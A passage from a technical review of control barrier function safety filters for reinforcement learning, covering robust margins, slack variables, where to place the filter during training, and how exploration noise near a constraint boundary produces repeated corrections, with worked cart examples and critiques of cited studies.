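One can also train a neural network to serve as h by penalising it wherever it breaks the barrier condition on sampled states. Networks can handle many more state variables than a grid, but a low training loss doesn't guarantee that the condition holds between the samples, so one still has to verify it over the whole set. Knoedler and colleagues add that naive training can produce a safe set that is tiny or empty. Training a classifier on safe and unsafe states is riskier still if the labels only record whether the system is currently in violation. A perfect classifier would then label the cart safe at a gap of 1 m and a speed of 2.5 m/s, because the cart has not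 yet crashed.

### A margin for model error

All of these methods rely on a model, and models have errors. Suppose the prediction of h one step ahead can be too high by at most ρ. The designer can compensate by adding ρ to the discrete condition:

predicted h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now) + ρ.

The true h(next) is then at least (1 − γ)h(now), so the guarantee still holds. This ρ is the robust margin.

The margin also makes the barrier more conservative than necessary when the model is right. If the policy keeps pushing towards the boundary, h settles where h = (1 − γ)h + ρ, which gives h = ρ/γ. For the velocity-controlled cart with ten updates a second and a gain of 1 per second, γ is 0.1, so a margin of 1 cm holds the cart 10 cm from the wall. With a gain of 5 per second, the same margin would hold it 2 cm away. A small gain amplifies the effect of the margin, so a designer who combines a small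 gain with a large margin may keep the system much farther from the boundary than intended.

The filter misses violations if ρ is too small and makes needless corrections if it's too large. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in simulation. A point mass had to follow a circle of radius 2 m while staying outside a sphere of radius 3 m with nearly the same centre, so the filter had to act throughout. An unknown force alternately pulled the mass towards the sphere and pushed it away. The figures are averages over ten trials.

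| Allowance for the unknown force | Time in violation | Average distance from the sphere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No force present (for comparison) | 0% | 0.04 m |
| Worst-case bound | 0% | 1.59 m |
| Adaptive estimate with an assumed formula, tuned | 42.5% | 0.28 m |
| Neural estimate with a 60% interval | 0% | 0.36 m |
| Neural estimate with an interval from their theorem | 0% | 2.62 m |

The neural estimate with the 60% interval has a weak formal guarantee, although it looks best. The interval contained the true force only 64% of the time, so the absence of violations in ten trials is partly due to the particular task. Pan and colleagues chose 60% because a wider interval made the filter too cautious early on. The interval from their theorem kept the mass even further from the boundary than the worst-case bound did.

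A small gain can also hide the lack of a margin for disturbances. Knoedler and colleagues flew a small quadcopter near an obstacle with two filters. One ignored disturbances, and the other, robust filter simulated 64 random disturbance sequences at each step and used the worst one. At a gain of 5, the filter that ignored disturbances always collided over six planned trajectories, and the robust one never did. The filter that ignored disturbances also avoided collisions when the gain was small enough, but they point out that it's hard to know in advance how small that is. The robust filter was safe at every gain they tried, so they could set the gain for performance alone. Its formal protection still covers only the disturbances it sampled.

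*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) takes the margin from an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and the size of its own error. The formula averages the networks' error estimates but omits the disagreement between their predictions, the usual sign that training data are scarce. It also subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted state rather than from h. For the cart, subtracting it from x makes the wall seem further away, so the filter becomes less cautious, a problem that subtracting the margin from h avoids.

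### Slack and infeasible programs

Even with a valid barrier, adding a margin can leave the program with no solution. At the boundary, for example, the filter has to raise h by ρ in a single step, which may be more than the actuators can do. Many designers therefore add a slack variable ξ ≥ 0 that relaxes the condition at a price:

minimise ½‖u − u_prop‖² + λξ² subject to L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −αh − ξ.

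The program always returns an action, and with a large weight λ it uses much slack only when necessary. In the braking example, it would return full or nearly full braking, which is sensible, but the cart would still hit the wall.

Slack weakens the guarantee by a calculable amount. If ξ never exceeds ε, the set h ≥ −ε/α, which Narava and colleagues call the ε-safe set, is forward invariant. For the velocity-controlled cart, slack of 0.1 m/s at a gain of 1 per second allows the cart to go up to 10 cm past x = 1, which may be fine if the boundary is a painted line but not if it is a wall. The penalty doesn't cap ξ, so the designer has to establish the bound ε separately.

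With a squared penalty, slack is slightly positive whenever the filter corrects an action, even if a permitted action exists. When no actuator limit is active, slack absorbs a share 1/(1 + 2λ‖L_g h‖²) of any shortfall. For λ = 10,000 and ‖L_g h‖ = 1, that share is 0.005%, which is harmless. If the action has only a weak effect on h, slack can absorb most of the shortfall, and the filter then barely changes the action. Logs should therefore record how large the slack is as well as how often it occurs. If the margin is zero and large slack persists at a state with h ≥ 0 as λ increases, the candidate is not a valid CBF there.

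### The robust Koopman filter study

Dhruv Kushwaha and Zoleikha Biron combined a learned model, a margin and slack in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*. A Koopman model adds functions of the state to the state itself, chosen so that the resulting vector z changes almost linearly: z(next) ≈ Az + Bu. Kushwaha and Biron added 32 functions and fitted A and B to 10,000 transitions from random rollouts. Their barrier function h is also linear in z, so the discrete barrier condition is linear in the action and the filter stays a quadratic program.

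They set ρ to the 95th percentile of the error in predicted h on another 2,000 transitions, γ to 0.9 and the slack weight to 10,000. They then trained a policy behind the filter with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, and penalized it for proposing actions that broke the condition. The constraints limited the cart's position in CartPole (a cart balancing a pole) and the forward speed of two simulated running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, and set a minimum altitude for a quadrotor. The table gives averages over three training runs, with plain SAC for comparison.

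| Task | Margin ρ | Steps in violation, filtered / plain | Return, filtered / plain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole, balancing | 0.0009 | 0% / 23.0% | 88.6 / 88.5 |
| CartPole, tracking | 0.0009 | 0% / 35.0% | 97.0 / 95.6 |
| Quadrotor, hovering | 0.0013 | 0.4% / 0.6% | 195.5 / 196.0 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.0013 | 0.4% / 12.5% | 170.6 / 195.8 |
| Walker | 0.698 | 37.0% / 77.8% | 2,607 / 3,803 |
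| HalfCheetah | 1.782 | 82.8% / 97.9% | 2,290 / 7,741 |

Kushwaha and Biron propose testing ρ before training, because the filter worked where ρ was small and failed where it was large. That's plausible, but the evidence is two easy systems and two hard ones, and the hard ones also have more state variables and sudden foot contacts. The size of ρ also depends on the units of h. A more informative test would compare ρ with the most that one action can raise h in one step.

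The CartPole result is less reliable than it looks. The paper reports a lowest h of 1.94 when balancing, but with the stated limits of ±0.2 m, neither barrier can exceed 0.4 inside the safe set. The benchmark's own cost measure was 9.6 both with and without the filter, although violations supposedly fell from 23% to zero. Both barriers also depend only on position, while the action is a force, so one action barely changes h at the next step.

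Adding vertical speed to the altitude barrier corrected this problem on the quadrotor, raising the measured effect of the action on h from 0.00005 to 0.0022. But if these figures use the same units as the program, the formula above implies that slack still absorbed about 91% of any shortfall. Much of the reduction in violations may therefore have come from the penalty on proposals. Plain SAC with a penalty in the reward reduced violations on the tracking task to 0.7%, with a higher return of 192.7.

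The paper attributes part of the failure on the running robots to the condition becoming trivially satisfied once h is far below zero, but the condition as written is hard to satisfy there. At h = −8 on Walker, the predicted next value must be at least 0.1 × (−8) + 0.698 = −0.10, which would require removing almost the whole violation in one step. Infeasibility and slack explain the failure better, and the paper reports high slack rates on both robots. On Walker, a version of SAC that limits only the average cost did much better than the filter, with 3.3% of steps in violation and a return of 2,801.

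Even where the program is feasible, a 95th-percentile margin gives limited assurance, because the error exceeds it on about one step in twenty. To cover 1,000 steps and two barriers with 98% confidence, the chance of a larger error must be at most 1 in 100,000 for each barrier at each step. Two thousand calibration samples are too few to establish that, so the formula returns an infinite margin, which no action can satisfy. The samples also came from random rollouts, and a trained policy visits different states.

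Kushwaha and Biron then varied γ on Walker, with one training run for each new value. A lower γ is stricter inside the safe set. At γ = 0.7, the filter overrode the policy on 85% of steps and learning collapsed, as mentioned earlier. Only 6.7% of the steps in that run were in violation, mostly because the robot had hardly learned to move.

The other run, with the high return and frequent violations, used γ = 0.5, which is even stricter in theory. The condition was infeasible at most steps, so slack made this filter the most permissive of the three, and it intervened on only 6.2% of steps. This may be partly because the ordering reverses outside the safe set, where a lower γ requires a slower return to the limit. With one run per setting, it's hard to say more. Checking early would not have revealed either failure. At 150,000 steps, all the settings appeared safe because the robot had not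 yet learned to run fast.

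## Choosing where the filter sits in training

A valid barrier guarantees safety whatever policy proposes the actions, so the designer can train the policy with or without the filter. A policy trained without the filter learns to control the unfiltered system, and the filter changes some of its actions after training. If training includes the filter, either as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy network, the policy can adapt to the corrections.

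Both ways of training with a filter are several years old. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2018 method by Gal Dalal and colleagues among those that make the correction the last layer of the network. In 2019 Cheng and colleagues placed a barrier filter between the learner and the system, and Yousef Emam and colleagues later extended the idea to robust barriers, which allow for model errors and disturbances. Later work has kept both arrangements but replaced many of the parts. Since 2019, general software has been able to differentiate through convex optimisation problems, so any convex filter can serve as a layer. Some recent filters are trained in simulation and need no hand-written barrier or equations of motion. Recent methods also tend to omit the second network that Cheng and colleagues trained to reproduce earlier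 corrections, and let the policy adapt to the filter by itself.

### Three placements

Most algorithms in this area train two networks together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the expected return, either from state x (the state value V(x)) or after taking action u in state x (the action value Q(x, u)). The loops below use an action value and a deterministic policy with added noise.

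With the filter only at deployment, training is ordinary reinforcement learning:

```
training:
    u_prop = policy(x) + noise
    x_next, r = system(x, u_prop)
    store (x, u_prop, r, x_next)
    move Q(x, u_prop) towards r + γ Q(x_next, policy(x_next))
    change the policy to raise Q(x, policy(x))
deployment:
    u_exec = filter(x, policy(x))
```

Nothing in this loop prevents violations, so training needs a simulator or a system that can survive them. The filter can be added to any existing policy, including one that somebody else trained, but the policy was trained without corrections. For the cart, a correction only means arriving later. A legged robot that receives a different joint command from the one its policy produced may end up in a posture that never occurred in training.

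With the filter as part of the environment, the correction happens before the system moves, but the learner still records its own proposal:

```
training:
    u_prop = policy(x) + noise
    u_exec = filter(x, u_prop)
    x_next, r = system(x, u_exec)
    store (x, u_prop, r, x_next)
    move Q(x, u_prop) towards r + γ Q(x_next, policy(x_next))
    change the policy to raise Q(x, policy(x))
deployment:
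    u_exec = filter(x, policy(x))
```

The learning algorithm doesn't change, because it treats the filter as another unknown part of the dynamics. The critic has to learn from data that proposing 0.5 m/s near the wall has the same effect as proposing 0.2 m/s.

With the filter as the last layer of the policy, the learner records the executed action, and the filter appears in both updates:

```
training:
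    u_prop = policy(x) + noise
    u_exec = filter(x, u_prop)
    x_next, r = system(x, u_exec)
    store (x, u_exec, r, x_next)
    u_next = filter(x_next, policy(x_next))
    move Q(x, u_exec) towards r + γ Q(x_next, u_next)
    change the policy to raise Q(x, filter(x, policy(x)))
deployment:
    u_exec = filter(x, policy(x))
```

The last training step requires the derivative of the filter's output with respect to the proposed action. With a single constraint, one can differentiate the filter's closed-form solution by hand. For a larger quadratic program, the software differentiates the equations that the optimal solution satisfies.

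The noise has to be added before filtering, because noise added to a filtered mean action can break the barrier condition. Markgraf and colleagues mention a method that filters the mean action before sampling and therefore has to filter again afterwards.

### Proposed and executed actions in the critic

For a given policy, the two training-time critics estimate the same returns under different labels. If F is the filter, then

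Q_env(x, u_prop) = Q_layer(x, F(x, u_prop)).

The environment critic accepts any action as input, but the layer critic has data only on permitted actions and extrapolates for any others. Mixing up the labels can therefore cause serious errors.

Suppose the cart is at x = 0.8 with a gain of 1 per second, so the filter limits it to 0.2 m/s. A programmer uses the environment loop but stores u_exec instead of u_prop. Trained on this data, the critic estimates a value of 10 for 0.1 m/s and 11 for 0.2 m/s. If it extrapolates linearly, its estimate for 0.5 m/s is 14, but the true value is 11 because the filter would reduce that command to 0.2 m/s. The policy then learns to propose 0.5 m/s, which the log records as 0.2 m/s, so no later data correct the estimate. The error also spreads to other states because the critic's target uses the value of the next proposed action. Leaving the filter out of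 the target in the layer loop causes the same problem.

The opposite mistake, storing u_prop in the layer loop, is milder. The critic then learns Q_env instead of Q_layer, but the two agree on permitted actions, and the loop only queries the critic on those. The critic may be less accurate near the limit if most of the recorded proposals lie far beyond it.

Algorithms for stochastic policies, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learn a state value V(x) and compute an advantage A for each step, which measures how much better the outcome was than V(x). They then make actions with positive advantages more likely. For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the basic update moves the mean in proportion to A(u − μ)/σ², where u must be the action the policy proposed before filtering.

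For example, if μ = 0.5 m/s and σ = 0.1 m/s at the same position, about 99.9% of proposals exceed the limit, and the filter changes each of them to 0.2 m/s. With the executed action in the formula, each such step contributes A × (0.2 − 0.5)/0.01 = −30A. If the estimate V(x) is 0.1 too low, so every advantage is 0.1, these contributions average about −3, and the policy slows down because of an error in the critic. They would average zero with proposed actions, which is correct because all these proposals had the same result. If V(x) were 0.1 too high, using executed actions would make the policy speed up and move further beyond the limit.

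The true probability of the executed action has no usable density, because a large share of it sits at a single point on the limit. Markgraf and colleagues instead rely on a 2020 proof by Sébastien Gros, Mario Zanon and Alberto Bemporad that combining the proposed action's log-probability with the executed action's advantage gives an unbiased gradient. *FAITH* takes the same approach in PPO, using the probabilities of proposed actions and the returns from filtered runs.

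These errors follow from the update rules. How much they harm performance in a real project depends on how the critic extrapolates, which Markgraf and colleagues did not test. Storing both actions at every step takes little memory and makes the errors easier to find.

### When the two training-time placements are equivalent

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both training-time placements have the same optimal state value function. In both, the policy proposes an action, the filter turns it into the executed action, and the environment returns a reward and a next state. The placements differ only in whether the filter counts as part of the policy or part of the environment, so any policy network earns the same return in either. When the filter is part of the environment, the learner can still follow any policy that uses only permitted actions, because the filter leaves those actions unchanged.

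The proof assumes that every reachable state has at least one permitted action, and that the set of permitted actions is convex, so that the nearest one is unique. It also compares optimal policies, which training on continuous states and actions rarely finds. Penalizing corrections changes the objective and can break the equivalence.

Their more practical result covers stochastic policies with a learned state value. A2C computes the advantage from terms of the form

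δ = r + γV(x_next) − V(x),

which contain no action, so it makes no difference whether the learner stored u_prop or u_exec. The log-probability uses the proposed action in both placements. If training starts from the same parameters with the same settings, every update of the policy and the critic is then identical. In their experiments, A2C accordingly earned the same return with either placement. For such an algorithm, there is no reason to build a differentiable layer.

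The proof doesn't cover PPO or SAC, two of the most widely used algorithms. Its argument probably extends to PPO, which also learns a state value, if the code uses proposed actions throughout, but it doesn't apply to SAC because SAC learns an action value.

With deterministic policies, the updates do differ. When the filter is placed in the environment, the update follows the slope of the learned critic. When the filter is a layer of the policy, the update multiplies that slope by the filter's derivative, which is zero when the cart's policy proposes more than the limit, an effect of action aliasing. Markgraf and colleagues compared the placements using TD3, which has a deterministic policy, on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and building energy management, with seven training runs per setting. The environment placement earned clearly higher returns on all but the pendulum, where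 the layer placement was slightly ahead. Several of the layer runs failed to converge.

Extra training terms that discourage corrections fixed the convergence problem, and the best layer variant matched or beat the environment placement with a correction penalty. But the layer variants took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Markgraf and colleagues call the unmodified environment placement a strong baseline and suggest using the layer when a higher return justifies the extra computing time. Their filters used precomputed safe sets rather than barrier functions, and the extra time depended on how hard the projection was to solve. It should be much smaller for a single barrier, where the projection has a closed form.

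### Whether training through a filter limits the final return

Many researchers have assumed that a filter during training lowers the return that a policy can eventually reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter doesn't. Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint forever, and let A_safe(x) be the set of actions that are certain to keep the next state in Ω*. A filter F is perfect if, at every x in Ω*,

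F(x, u) ∈ A_safe(x) for every action u, and F(x, u) = u for every u in A_safe(x).

Such a filter blocks every action that would leave Ω* and no others. The theorem puts it in the environment and makes three claims:

- The system never leaves Ω* during training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered problem.
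- If a policy is within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, then the same policy run through the same filter is within ε of the best return that any always-safe policy can earn.

The argument for the last claim is short. The best value in the filtered environment satisfies

V*(x) = sup over all u of [r(x, F(x, u)) + γ E V*(x_next)].

The outputs of F are exactly the actions in A_safe(x), so searching over all proposals gives the same result as searching over the safe actions. The equation is therefore the same as the one for the constrained problem, and it has only one bounded solution when γ is below 1. The proof doesn't require F to choose the nearest safe action. Replacing every unsafe proposal with full braking would leave the optimum unchanged, although the policy might take longer to find it.

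A barrier filter is usually not perfect. For the velocity-controlled cart with ten updates a second, every command up to 10(1 − x) is safe, so only a gain of 10 per second gives a perfect filter. With a lower gain, the same proof works with K(x) in place of A_safe(x), but it shows only that training approaches the best return among policies that meet the barrier condition. Suppose the cart has a top speed of 0.5 m/s and earns one point for each second it spends beyond x = 0.98 in a ten-second run. The best safe policy earns about 8.0 points, but the best possible score behind a filter is 7.9 with a gain of 5 and 5.8 with a gain of 1, however long training continues.

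The filter does not have to be perfect for this result to hold, though. The return stays the same as long as the filter leaves the actions of one optimal safe policy unchanged. This condition makes precise the phrase "sufficiently permissive" in Oh and colleagues' summary. A tight barrier therefore does not reduce the return in the long run if the task keeps the system away from the boundary, as with the balancing pendulum. The gain does matter for the cart, because its reward is highest next to the wall.

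An experiment in *FAITH* illustrates both cases. A point with limited acceleration had to stay between −1 and 1, while the reward increased towards −2 and 2. PPO trained through an exact barrier reached a return of −219.40, compared with −219.37 for the analytically optimal safe controller. PPO trained through a barrier that ignored the acceleration limit reached only −241.39 at a gain of 0.5, and at a gain of 3 it violated the constraint in every run. An invalid barrier can thus be too strict at one gain, causing a loss of return that PPO couldn't recover through training, and unsafe at another.

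The theorem also assumes that the filter stays fixed. If the designer updates its model, margin or gain during training, the learner faces changing dynamics, which the convergence claim doesn't cover. The claim applies only to algorithms that already have a convergence guarantee. Oh and colleagues give the example of tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action. The proof also assumes suitable step sizes and enough exploration under the filter. There is generally no proof that large neural networks will reach the best policy, with or without a filter.

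The theorem also doesn't cover how long training takes, which Oh and colleagues explicitly leave open, so two filters with the same optimum can differ greatly after a million steps. Its result holds in the limit as ε goes to zero, so it doesn't rule out losses from persistent noise. A cart whose commands always vary by 0.1 m/s can't hold the best position, and its return stays below the optimum by some fixed amount.

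Oh and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car with two driven wheels. The car had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and circle quickly inside a square wall in the other. They trained SAC through a learned filter that accepted a proposed action only if a simulated fallback policy could then bring the car almost to a stop within 100 steps. The filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task. Final returns matched those of unfiltered SAC on the goal task and clearly exceeded them on the circling task, where training also converged faster.

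The comparison omits the training needed to build the filter. The filter's fallback policy took two million simulated steps to train, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the task policies. The count of zero violations covers only the task training. Neither task has a known optimum, so the results show only that filtered training did at least as well as unfiltered training, which is weaker than the theorem's claim.

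### Evidence on training with the deployed filter

If a filter will be present at deployment, the choice is whether to train the policy with it too. *FAITH* tests this directly. Its filter is a neural network that learns from simulated experience to predict how severe the worst future violation would be after each action, and it has no formal guarantee. The full method trains the policy with PPO on filtered runs, using the ordinary task reward, while the comparison trains the policy without the filter. Each result is an average over three training runs.

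| Task | Trained through the filter: return / safe runs | Not trained through the filter: return / safe runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point with limited acceleration | −220.64 / 100% | −230.45 / 97.5% |
| Car driving in a circle | 19.20 / 100% | 8.96 / 98.4% |

On the car task, return fell by more than half, though it varied widely between runs (standard deviation 5.21). The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the policy's adaptation, because the filter was learning at the same time. *FAITH* suggests that a policy that proposed more unsafe actions also gave the filter worse training data. Another variant trained a new policy through the finished, fixed filter and earned returns of −221.09 and 18.46, close to the full method. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on training the policy and filter together, so a team can finish and check the filter before training the policy.

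Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, compared where to place the filter using a contest between two simulated four-legged robots. In the symmetric version, each robot tries to be the first to reach the opposite end of a small field. In the asymmetric version, one attacks and the other defends. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues first trained a filter against an adversary, then trained policies with the filter in place and kept it at deployment. They also trained policies with four standard methods that use no filter, and tested each with and without the same filter added at deployment. The table shows average win rates over five training runs.

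| Training method | Symmetric game: no filter / filter added | Asymmetric game: no filter / filter added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% / 51.3% | 68.1% / 46.0% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% / 53.5% | 51.4% / 41.6% |
| Budget for violations | 37.6% / 40.5% | 22.3% / 30.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% / 44.6% | 63.0% / 49.5% |
| Trained through the filter | filter always present: 76.5% | filter always present: 77.5% |

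Adding the filter at deployment made the policies safer in seven of the eight cases, by up to 24.5 percentage points, but win rates rose in four cases and fell in the other four. Wu and colleagues write that the filter changed win rates by at most 7.4 points, which is true only of the symmetric game. In the asymmetric game, the policies trained with early termination lost 22 points. They attribute the weak results to the filter repeatedly interrupting policies that keep proposing unsafe actions in some states. That is plausible, but the metrics they list don't include an intervention rate that could confirm it. Even the policies trained through the filter broke a rule in 10% of symmetric games and 12% of asymmetric ones.

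Adding a filter only at deployment doesn't always reduce return much. In a *FAITH* experiment, a simulated humanoid had to follow velocity commands without entering protected areas. The unfiltered policy had a return of 2,428 but stayed out of those areas in only 80.4% of 4,096 runs. Adding a simple barrier filter with a gain of 1 at deployment lowered the return to 2,362 and raised the share of safe runs to 99.7%. The full *FAITH* method, which trains the policy through its filter, had almost the same return, 2,365, but 99.95% of its runs were safe, leaving about 2 unsafe runs instead of 12.

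The late filter probably did well here because it changed only the velocity command, not the joint commands. The walking policy had already learned to follow many different velocities, so the corrected commands were similar to those it had seen in training. The gain still mattered, since a gain of 5 lowered the share of safe runs to 94.8% and a gain of 0 reduced the return to 2,094. With a late filter, the designer has to find a good gain by trial, because the policy can't adapt to a poor one.

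## How exploration noise near the boundary produces repeated corrections

During training, the filter receives the policy's intended action plus exploration noise. Far from the boundary, the filter leaves almost every noisy action unchanged. Close to the boundary, where good policies often operate, it can change the action on a large share of steps even if the policy's mean action is always permitted.

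### Why good policies run near the boundary

Suppose a robot has to get past a round obstacle of radius 1 m, starting 2 m from its centre and finishing at the same distance on the opposite side. The shortest path runs straight to the obstacle's edge, follows the edge for about a metre and leaves in another straight line. It is 4.51 m long, compared with 4.74 m for a path that stays 20 cm clear of the obstacle. If the reward favours early arrival, the policy can benefit from giving up that clearance, which shortens the path by about 5%. Similarly, if the reward increases with speed, the best permitted speed is the speed limit itself.

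In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) designed three simulated tasks with this conflict. In the first, a motor with limited torque holds a pole, and the reward is highest at about 0.41 radians from upright, the largest angle at which the motor can keep the pole balanced. A small overshoot can therefore make a fall unavoidable, although the stated safety limit is much further away, at 1.5 radians. In the second, a cart balancing a pole earns more reward the further it moves from the centre of a track with limits at ±0.9. The third rewards swinging the pole as far as possible without reaching the horizontal. A fourth task, keeping the pole upright, has no such conflict.

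Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when average cost is limited and every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the limit, every optimal policy within the limit meets it exactly. Their proof shows that if a policy's average cost were below the limit, mixing in a small share of a higher-reward policy that exceeds the limit would increase its reward while keeping its average cost within the limit.

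The proof doesn't carry over to a state constraint, because a policy that hits the wall even occasionally violates the constraint. The conclusion can also fail, for example when the largest reward is behind the wall and the only other reward is at x = 0.2. The best safe policy then stops at x = 0.2 and never goes near the boundary. Running near the boundary is common, but one has to check for it in each task.

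### The average effect of cutting noise on one side

The proposed action is μ + σε, where μ is the policy's mean action, σ is the standard deviation of its noise and ε is a standard normal random number. The executed action is the smaller of μ + σε and c, where c is the highest action that the filter permits in the current state.

Define d = (c − μ)/σ, the distance from the mean to the limit in standard deviations. The filter corrects the proposal whenever ε exceeds d, which has probability

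1 − Φ(d),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Each correction removes σ(ε − d), so the average reduction over all steps, corrected or not, is

σ ∫ from d to ∞ of (z − d)φ(z) dz = σ[φ(d) − d(1 − Φ(d))],

where φ is the standard normal density. The first term comes from the fact that the integral of zφ(z) from d to infinity equals φ(d).

Before filtering, noise towards the boundary and noise away from it cancel on average. The filter cuts only the noise towards the boundary, so the average executed action points further inward than the policy's mean. This happens even though each correction is the smallest that satisfies the barrier condition.

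| Distance from mean to limit, d | Share of steps the filter corrects | Average reduction in the action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.008σ |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.083σ |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.198σ |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.399σ |
| −0.5 | 69.1% | 0.698σ |
| −1 | 84.1% | 1.083σ |

The effect shrinks quickly as the mean moves away from the limit. Moving the mean from one standard deviation away to two cuts the share of corrected steps by a factor of seven and the average reduction by a factor of ten.

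The same formula works for actions with several components, provided the noise is independent and equally large in each, and only one barrier constraint is active. Let s be the amount by which the mean action clears the barrier condition, s = L_f h + L_g h μ + αh. Then d = s/(σ‖L_g h‖), and the average executed action is

μ + σ[φ(d) − d(1 − Φ(d))] · L_g hᵀ/‖L_g h‖.

For the robot following the edge of the round obstacle, the added term points directly away from the obstacle. Its magnitude is 0.057 m/s with 5 cm of clearance, a gain of 1 per second and σ = 0.2 m/s. So a robot intended to move parallel to the edge drifts away from it at about 6 cm/s, at least initially.

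The filter moves every corrected proposal exactly onto the limit, so at d = 0.25 it executes the same action on 40% of visits to a state. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in their survey and benchmark, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that training then explores actions on the edge of the permitted set far more than those inside it.

Redrawing the noise until a proposal passes would avoid this pile-up, but it would lower the average command further. The reduction would be σφ(d)/Φ(d), which at d = 0.25 is 0.65σ instead of 0.29σ. This is because redrawing replaces a slightly excessive command with a random permitted one, often well below the limit, whereas the nearest-action filter reduces it only to the limit.

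The shift in the average command comes from treating the two directions of noise differently. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, instead blend the proposal with a known safe action, using a weight λ on the safe action that increases with risk. If λ depends only on the state, the proposal's mean μ becomes (1 − λ)μ + λu_safe, its standard deviation σ becomes (1 − λ)σ, and the noise remains symmetric. Suppose a cart's average command is to hold its position and the safe action is to stop. Blending then reduces the noise without changing the average command. But a Gaussian has some probability above any limit, so blending alone doesn't enforce the barrier condition at every step.

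### The cart with noisy commands

For the cart, these formulas give exact averages. The following figures are a calculation, not an experiment. Suppose the best place to unload is x = 0.95, and the policy steers towards it by proposing

u = (0.95 − x) + σε.

With a gain of α = 1 per second, the filter permits u ≤ 1 − x. The mean command is 0.05 m/s below this limit wherever the cart is, so d = 0.05/σ. Without noise, the filter never intervenes, and the cart settles at 0.95.

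With σ = 0.2 m/s, d is 0.25. The filter corrects about 40% of steps for as long as the noise lasts, reducing the average command by 0.057 m/s. The cart stops drifting at a mean position of 0.893, where its mean command cancels this reduction, and keeps moving around that point. Moving back from the wall doesn't make corrections less frequent, because the policy's forward command increases by exactly as much as the limit.

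| Noise σ (m/s) | Aim point | Steps the filter corrects | Mean position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0% | 0.950 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 16% | 0.946 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 31% | 0.930 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 40% | 0.893 |
| 0.2 | 1.069 | 63% | 0.950 |
| 0 | 1.069 | 100% | approaches 1 |

Increasing the noise σ from 0.05 to 0.2 multiplies the share of corrected steps by 2.5 and the distance between the mean position and the target by 14.

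Most of these corrections aren't needed to keep the cart off the wall. At x = 0.95 and ten updates a second, only a command above 0.5 m/s would carry the cart into the wall before the next update. With σ = 0.2, the policy proposes such a command 0.6% of the time. The barrier condition with a gain of 1 rejects every command above 0.05 m/s, which is 40% of proposals. With a gain of 5 it would reject 11%. This over-correction requires both the noise, which produces commands above the limit, and the small gain, which sets the limit low enough that ordinary commands exceed it.

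A robust margin makes the over-correction worse. As described earlier, a margin of 1 cm at this gain and update rate holds the cart at least 10 cm from the wall, so a noise-free cart aiming for 0.95 stops at 0.90. With noise of σ = 0.2, the filter corrects 60% of steps and the mean position falls to 0.843. The cart is then more than 10 cm short of its target, about half because of the margin and half because of the noise.

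### How the policy comes to aim behind the wall

A learner that earns less at 0.893 than at 0.95 will change its policy to get closer. Suppose that it can move the aim point a, so that the policy proposes (a − x) + σε. The mean position is then

a − σ[φ(d) − d(1 − Φ(d))], with d = (1 − a)/σ.

Moving the aim point forward by a centimetre moves the mean position forward by Φ(d) centimetres, where Φ(d) is the share of steps that the filter leaves unchanged. On the other steps, the filter executes the limit regardless of the aim point. At a = 0.95, the mean position moves forward 6 mm per centimetre. As the aim point moves forward, the filter corrects more steps, so each further centimetre moves the mean position less.

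To average 0.95 with σ = 0.2, the policy has to aim at about 1.069, almost 7 cm behind the wall, and the filter then corrects about 63% of steps. The learner's response to corrections therefore causes more of them. With σ = 0.05, the policy only has to aim at 0.955, and the share of corrected steps rises from 16% to 18%. If the best unloading place were 0.98, a policy with σ = 0.2 would have to aim at about 1.18, and the filter would correct 82% of steps.

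Aiming further forward has a second benefit when the filter is on. If the policy proposes more than the filter allows on most steps, the filter cuts off most of the noise and the cart moves more steadily. At ten updates a second, moving the aim from 0.95 to 1.069 reduces the standard deviation of the cart's position from 3.1 cm to 2.1 cm.

The cart's policy can learn to aim behind the wall without any error in the learning algorithm, because aiming there increases the return while the noise is on. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, note that policies usually learn as if their actions had not been clipped. They derive another unbiased estimate of the gradient that accounts for the clipping and has lower variance. With a better estimate, the cart's policy would only learn the same aim point more reliably.

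The problem appears once the noise is off. The policy proposes a speed of 1.069 − x, which exceeds the limit by 0.069 m/s at every position, so the filter corrects every step. The cart follows the limit and creeps up to the wall instead of stopping 5 cm short of it, at x = 0.95, as the policy seemed to have learned to do. Without the filter, a cart starting at x = 0 reaches the wall after about 2.7 s, still moving at 0.069 m/s.

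### What the corrections cost

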